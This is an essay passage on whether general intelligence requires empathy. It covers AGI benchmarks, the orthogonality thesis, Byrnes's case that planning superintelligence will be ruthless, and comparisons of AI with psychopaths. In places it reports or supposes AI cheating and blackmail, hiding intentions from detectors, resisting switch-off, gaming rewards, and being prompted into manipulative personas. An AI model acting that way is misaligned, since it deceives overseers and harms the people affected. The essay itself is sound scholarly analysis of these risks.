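Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the overall score alone. A system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. The same caution applies to a system that scores 98 percent but never realises that a colleague has misunderstood its instructions. Theory of mind was not the main obstacle for the models they tested. In 2025, GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind but zero for long-term memory storage, and scored 57 percent overall.

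None of the tasks requires the system to feel anything. In one, it has to say "I spilled my coffee on my shirt. Today's just not my day" with a sigh between the two sentences, and a good imitation of a sigh would be enough.

### One weakness out of ten

Google DeepMind's framework gives social ability a larger role. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, two of which, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that combine the other eight. Social cognition includes reading facial expressions and tone of voice, reasoning about other people's beliefs, desires and emotions, and using social skills such as cooperation and negotiation.

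Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks and reporting where each system falls in the human range for each faculty, rather than adding the faculties up. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The researchers conclude that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They expect such a system to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. For example, they expect one with poor social understanding to struggle in complex dealings with people.

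A machine that was brilliant at engineering but had no social cognition would therefore fail this test, however well it did on the other nine faculties. But a machine that failed only at emotion might still pass. If its score for social cognition were an average across many tasks, skill at bargaining and at predicting people's beliefs could make up for being poor at recognising grief.

The framework requires even less empathy. Burnell and colleagues judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system could predict grief without sharing it. They count deception and persuasion as social skills, while noting that both can be harmful, so a skilled con artist would do well. They evaluate a system's values separately, based on what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

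It may be some time before anyone can apply this standard properly. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, published when Google DeepMind announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named social cognition as one of the five areas with the largest gaps in testing and offered prizes for new tests.

### Why should humans set the standard?

Legg and Hutter objected in 2007 that tests designed for people are too anthropocentric to measure machine intelligence. Definitions based on humans seem to draw arbitrary boundaries. Hendrycks and colleagues include musical judgement but leave out touch and physical skill. Under their definition, a well-educated adult who went completely deaf would lose at least 8 points for speech recognition, rhythm, musical judgement and auditory working memory. That is four times the loss for having no theory of mind, yet nobody would say that going deaf makes a person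 less generally intelligent.

Many people would also fail DeepMind's standard. If lagging means scoring below the human median, and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. We don't usually conclude that an accountant who is bad with people lacks general intelligence, so it seems unfair to conclude this about a machine with the same profile.

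Both groups accept part of the criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for artificial systems. Legg himself co-wrote the DeepMind framework. There is still good reason to start with humans, because they are the only clear example of general intelligence available. Most AI systems will also work among people, so a weakness in understanding people causes practical problems that a poor sense of rhythm does not.

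Defining general intelligence by what a system can learn could avoid much of the arbitrariness. An alien mathematician who had never met a human would do terribly on a test of human emotions, but this would show only that the alien was unfamiliar with us. If it lived with people for ten years and still couldn't predict when they get angry, it would have a real gap in its ability to learn. Human emotions follow patterns, and a mind that can learn almost any other pattern should be able to learn these.

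The same test would work for the model trained on technical manuals. Its developers could give it thousands of customer complaints and see whether it learned to predict which replies would make customers angrier. If it did, its earlier inability would be no more evidence against its general intelligence than a child's inability to do algebra before being taught it. If it couldn't learn this, despite learning equally complicated patterns elsewhere, its intelligence would be broad but incomplete. I expect a general learner would succeed, though nobody has run the experiment.

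### Superintelligence and other minds' experience

Definitions of superintelligence are more demanding. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". This definition requires emotional understanding, because a system could hardly have better social skills than any human without it. The definition leaves open whether the system is conscious. It would require compassion only if wisdom does, and psychologists disagree about whether wisdom requires compassion.

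Hendrycks and colleagues use a later version from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows for exceptions, so a system that was far better than humans at everything except comforting people might still qualify. That depends on how many of the domains we care about involve other people's feelings, and a great many do.

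In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce argues that IQ tests neglect social cognition and the ability to take other perspectives. His alternative, "full-spectrum" superintelligence, includes understanding what other minds experience. In his view, pain and joy are part of the world, so a mind that doesn't know what they are like is ignorant of something real, however much physics it knows. Pearce also thinks that ordinary digital computers cannot have unified conscious experience, which would rule them out as full-spectrum superintelligences.

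In a thought experiment published by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1982, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what red looks like. Some philosophers say she learns a new fact, while others say she gains only an ability, such as the ability to imagine red. On either view, she lacked something before she saw red, and a mind that had never felt grief would lack something similar.

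Lacking emotion might make little practical difference. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied 12 people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. The participants judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. But when they watched videos of injuries without seeing or hearing how the victims reacted, they tended to underestimate the pain. Having felt pain apparently helps people estimate it without those cues, though a person or machine could also learn from data how much various injuries hurt.

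Pearce's argument is more convincing about what complete knowledge requires than about what general intelligence requires. No human knows what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes, but hardly anyone thinks humans therefore lack general intelligence. Pearce could consistently reply that humans aren't full-spectrum superintelligences either, but then a mind could fall short of that ideal and still be as generally intelligent as we are.

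### Understanding, sharing and feeling

| Definition | Emotional understanding | Affective empathy | Felt emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Useful only where it earns reward | Not required | Not required |
| Psychometric *g* | May raise the score, but no minimum | Not required | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Some required for a full score | Not required | Not required |
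| Burnell and colleagues | Required as part of social cognition, though other skills might compensate | Not required | Not required |
| Bostrom (1998) | Required for social skills | Not required | Left open |
| Pearce | Required | Required, if knowing what others feel means sharing it | Required |

Several definitions of intelligence require some understanding of people, but only minority views such as Pearce's require feeling. Pessoa doubts that true intelligence can exist without emotion, and thinks emotion serves functions that intelligence needs. Pearce thinks that knowing what experience is like is part of intelligence itself.

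If Pessoa were right and the work also required feeling, no mind without feeling could get a full score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition or match humans on all ten of DeepMind's faculties, even though neither definition mentions feeling.

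## Would greater intelligence bring empathy with it?

Most definitions of general intelligence don't require a mind to share anyone's feelings, but empathy might still come with intelligence. Among people the link is weak, since callous people score only slightly lower than others on intelligence tests. Some people expect a stronger link in minds far more intelligent than ours, either because such minds would see how much they gain from cooperating or because they would fully understand suffering.

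### Cooperation

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an essay against what he called the "Scary Idea", that advanced AI would very probably destroy humanity unless its designers could prove it safe. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AI that wiped people out for a quick gain would lose endless opportunities for mutual benefit. The commenter considered an AI less intelligent if it did worse than it could.

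Game theorists study this kind of choice with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal earns more points in a single round whatever the other player does, but when the game is repeated, a player can punish betrayal by never cooperating again.

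Suppose that a point in the next round is worth δ times as much as a point now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Against a partner who punishes in this way, the two strategies are worth:

- Always cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Betraying: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 points per round while both cooperate. A player who betrays the other earns 5 points in that round but only 1 in each later round, because the other stops cooperating. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before, cooperation is at least as good as betrayal when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points in total and betrayal 14. Neither player has to care what happens to the other, so the benefits of cooperation don't show that an intelligent agent needs empathy.

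Self-interest becomes a less reliable reason to cooperate when one player grows much stronger. If betrayal pays 50 because the stronger player can seize everything the weaker one owns, the threshold of patience needed for cooperation rises to 47/49, or about 0.96. A very patient agent would still cooperate, and the commenter thought that more intelligent creatures tend to be more patient. But patience favors cooperation only if the stronger player would lose something later by betraying the weaker one.

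| The stronger player's position | Points for betraying | Points per round afterwards | δ needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched with its partner | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Barely needs its partner | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Can seize a great deal | 50 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Better off without its partner | 5 | 3.5 | No value is high enough |

The commenter's critics had the last case in mind. One asked how much empathy the commenter had for an *E. coli* bacterium. The commenter said none, because nobody can play mutually beneficial games with a bacterium. This is a major concession, since a superintelligence might have just as little to gain from cooperating with people.

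Another participant defended cooperation on the grounds of comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one and spending the time on legal work. But the lawyer can't turn the secretary into a second lawyer, whereas a superintelligence might be able to turn people, and the resources they live on, into more computers.

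An intelligent agent has a better reason to change its goals when it needs others to trust it. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent may miss good deals if potential partners don't trust it. A selfish agent might therefore become less selfish by deciding to value keeping its promises as an end in itself, and letting others verify that it had done so. But this works only with partners who have something to offer and can inspect the agent's goals, and keeping promises doesn't require feeling anything for anyone.

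### Understanding suffering

The second argument, from Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, is that a mind that fully understood suffering would not casually cause it, whether or not the sufferers were useful to it. Pearce compares this understanding to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else touched feel the touch on their own bodies. In his view, a superintelligence with a much more complete version would feel others' pain as its own. Sociopaths know that their victims suffer, but Pearce thinks their knowledge is inadequate because they don't represent what the suffering is like.

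Knowing what pain is like is different from being in pain. Someone who broke a leg last year knows how it feels but isn't in pain now. A superintelligence might know how a person's broken leg feels in the same way, without wanting to help. Even if the person's pain did hurt the superintelligence, it could stop the hurt by ignoring the person.

Gordon Worley, commenting on Pearce's article, objected that the argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others with the same machinery it uses to represent itself, as humans do. A defender of Pearce distinguished full understanding from power in reply, and accepted that an AI with no feelings could "take over the world". So even if Pearce is right about complete understanding, an AI could become extremely capable without it.

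Iashvili (2024), in *Beyond Competence*, makes the weaker claim that an AI that understood what it was doing would be capable of doubt. He would prefer an irresolute "Hamlet-AI" to an efficient "Eichmann-AI", partly because someone might talk the Hamlet-AI out of a terrible plan. That is plausible if the AI already has some value that the plan would violate. If it only wanted to count grains of sand, self-doubt might just lead it to recheck its count.

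Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, compared knowing and caring in a simple simulation. Two agents each have either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a one-in-ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. Only one agent, the possessor, has access to food, and it can either eat or pass food to its partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man trained the possessor by reinforcement learning under four conditions:

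| Could it see its partner's energy? | Did its partner's need count as partly its own? | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when its partner was low |

Yoshida and Man could have predicted the second result before training, because passing food never raised the possessor's own energy, so a selfish agent should always eat. Seeing whether someone's energy is high or low is also much less than fully understanding suffering. The simulation therefore clearly illustrates that information about need isn't a motive to help, but it can't refute Pearce. When the possessor did care about its partner, seeing the partner's energy let it help at the right times.

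When the partner's need counted, it had half the weight of the possessor's own. The same weight would protect a weak player in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a player who betrays the other gains 50 points while the victim loses 100, and that mutual cooperation gives each player 3. An agent that gave the other player's points half weight would value betrayal at 50 − 50 = 0 and mutual cooperation at 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so it would cooperate even if the two were never going to meet again. Yoshida and Man call their mechanism affective empathy, but nothing suggests that the agents feel anything, and a weight in a calculation is enough to produce the behaviour.

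### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes the distinction between knowing and caring. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A superintelligence might therefore want only to make as many paperclips as possible, even if that used up the planet. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

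In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version, partly by pointing to AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximising agent that would pursue almost anything the reward measured.

Many of the thesis's opponents are moral realists, who think that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover moral facts as it discovers mathematical ones, and then act on them. Bostrom replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

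Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), examines several other objections. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an agent better than humans at every kind of thinking would also be better at reconsidering its goals, so it should notice that paperclips aren't worth destroying the world for. Dung answers that the agent could reconsider its goals but would have no motive to. Giving up paperclips would be a mistake by the standard of its present goal, because it would lead to fewer paperclips.

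Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be drives such as hunger, which we don't revise. This reply is weakened by the fact that people do change their deepest goals, and some have starved themselves to death for political causes. His better reply is that AI systems acquire goals differently. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, however silly. Dung cites a program that collected points in a video game by going round in circles instead of playing as its designers intended. It got better at earning the reward, but this did not lead it to reassess the reward.

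Olle Häggström has described how moral realism could guarantee that a superintelligence would be moral. Objective moral truths would have to exist, the superintelligence would have to be able to know them, and internalism would have to be true. Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 percent towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

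Even those who hold both views shouldn't be reassured, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose a machine writes excellent essays on why killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. An internalist would say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the machine would be no less intelligent or dangerous.

Peter Railton makes the more modest suggestion that learning to notice what matters morally may be hard to separate from learning about everything else, so capable AI systems would tend to become responsive to morality by default. Language models fit the first half fairly well, since they learned a great deal about people's feelings from the same text they learned other things from. But this doesn't show that they act on that knowledge. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world tasks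 from just any reward. If it couldn't, high intelligence would put some limits on an agent's goals.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd that a paperclip-maximising AI would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people, yet never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious. I think the orthogonality thesis is probably true as a claim about which minds are possible, but it is little help in predicting which minds people will build.

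### Are planning systems ruthless by default?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and be indifferent to human life unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes starts from the fact that impressive achievements don't happen by chance, so an AI that built innovative companies for years would need some way of finding the right actions. He thinks only two ways work in practice. One is to want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism. Planning programs and reinforcement learning work like this. The other is to imitate skilled humans, which he believes is the source of nearly all of language models' abilities.

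AI that searches for ways to reach an objective is ruthless because it considers any route that might work. If the objective is that a person should be happy, forcibly drugging the person may score well. Penalizing the AI for lying in effect penalizes it for getting caught. Humans also search for ways to get what they want, but Byrnes thinks evolution gave us social instincts that make us care about one another. Language models are milder because the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless, but they can still behave badly, as the cheating and blackmail in Anthropic's study of Claude's emotion representations show.

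Byrnes doesn't expect this mildness to last. He thinks that if language models continue to depend on imitation, they will never get far beyond what humans already know, and another kind of AI will become superintelligent instead. If developers do get language models that far, he thinks it will be by making them search for outcomes, which will bring the ruthlessness back. To explain what he means by "far", he imagines sealing millions of models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry without outside help, but he thinks today's models would fail to do the same.

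AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so they can already go further beyond existing human knowledge than a reader of this argument might expect. But solving a problem that people have posed is much easier than founding one science after another. If reinforcement learning contributed a lot to these proofs, Byrnes's argument implies that systems trained this way will become more ruthless as they improve.

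One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that humans are the obvious counterexample, since they plan well enough to build civilisations and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees that this means a solution probably exists, but says nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent of social instincts into an AI.

Another reader thought that developers could keep training a model's character while it learned new things. People interpret new experiences through values they already hold, which often strengthens those values, and a model might do the same. Byrnes replied that a system that learns indefinitely needs some test of which new ideas to keep. He expects that test to act as an objective, and he expects the kindness the system learned by imitation to be diluted as more of its knowledge comes from elsewhere. His reply is weaker here, because developers could make good character part of the test.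 They might do this badly, but then the ruthlessness would come from poor design, not from planning itself.

A third objection was that humans evolved kindness because they are good at spotting cheats, and developers could select AI systems in a similar way. Developers can watch everything a system does and may learn to read its internal states. Byrnes answered that a clever, ruthless agent can copy any behaviour that works, including honesty, for as long as someone is watching. If developers train a system against a detector of bad intentions, they may also teach it to hide those intentions. The outcome depends on whether overseers can keep up with the systems they inspect, and neither side showed whether they can.

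Other commenters doubted that people are as kind as Byrnes assumes, and listed conquests, massacres and factory farming. He responded by imagining an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter in a blizzard, where nobody will ever know what she does. Byrnes expects more than 90 percent of mothers to comfort their daughters there. One commenter accepted that parents care about their children but thought that such feelings are often weaker than other incentives. A superintelligence with ordinary human kindness would therefore be much better than a ruthless one, but people might still have reason to fear it.

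### Is an AI like a psychopath?

Byrnes uses "sociopath" loosely, for an agent with no concern for others, but the neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry takes the comparison with psychopathy more seriously. In a 2023 article in Fortune, he warns against giving AI the power to act on its decisions, because an AI in charge would be a "perfect psychopath" with no emotion, empathy or moral compass. In his example, an AI asked to solve the climate crisis might begin by drastically reducing the human population. But the problem in this example is a badly chosen goal. An unfeeling AI whose goal counted every death as a terrible harm would reject the plan, and many people with strong emotions have carried out massacres.

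*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023) argues that teaching machines to recognise emotions and act sympathetically without giving them anything like shared feeling promotes sociopathic behaviour. The group, which includes Damasio and Man, wants AI to be "artificially vulnerable", with a condition of its own to protect. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports Damasio's view that an empathic AI must act as if what happens to others were happening to itself.

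Yoshida and Man's simulation supports only the second part of this proposal. Every possessor was vulnerable in the simple sense that its energy could run low, but possessors shared food only when their partner's need also counted. Vulnerability without that link could make matters worse, because a machine with something to lose has more reason to stop people from switching it off.

Man and Damasio earlier claimed that an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others would make the robot behave ethically. Siegfried calls this "just a bit optimistic" in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. Bloom's case against empathy gives a reason to agree with Siegfried, since a robot that shared its owner's feelings might be unfair to everyone else.

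The most careful comparison of AI agents with psychopaths is *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (2025), by the legal scholar Nerantzi. Nerantzi describes both as "amoral" yet "rational", meaning that they lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can find effective ways to reach their goals. Nerantzi compares only people who are callous and manipulative without being impulsive, and AI agents that choose actions to achieve goals people have given them.

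The comparison captures something important, which is that an agent can recognise distress, respond with the right words and still give it no weight. But as a description of real people it exaggerates, since those with psychopathy differ only modestly from others in empathy on average. Nerantzi also lists differences between the two, such as the lack of good evidence that AI is conscious and the fact that it doesn't choose its own goals. Some of these differences affect how each might behave:

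| | People with psychopathy | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Desires | Want things for themselves, such as money, status or excitement | May pursue a goal that has nothing to do with their own benefit |
| Bodies | Can be hurt, imprisoned or killed | Can often be copied, so losing one machine may matter little |
| Feelings | Have many emotions, including some feeling for others | Nobody knows whether they have any |
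| Stability | Personality changes slowly | Instructions can change how a chatbot behaves within seconds |

These differences make some familiar safeguards less useful. As Crable notes, human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to them. The threat of prison can restrain a selfish person who wants to stay free. An AI that cared only about making paperclips might accept its own destruction if copies of it could carry on. It would also lack the boredom and quick temper that lead many people with psychopathy to ruinous decisions, so it could be more patient and harder to catch.

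Chatbots also differ from human psychopaths in that they can take on a psychopathic personality on request. Crable describes research by Roshni Lulla, a psychology student at the University of Southern California, who found that a little prompting was enough to make chatbots adopt psychopathic, manipulative or narcissistic personalities. Strongly prosocial prompts had less effect and left them "just kind of neutral". A test that would reveal a callous person might therefore miss a chatbot that becomes callous only after the next instruction.
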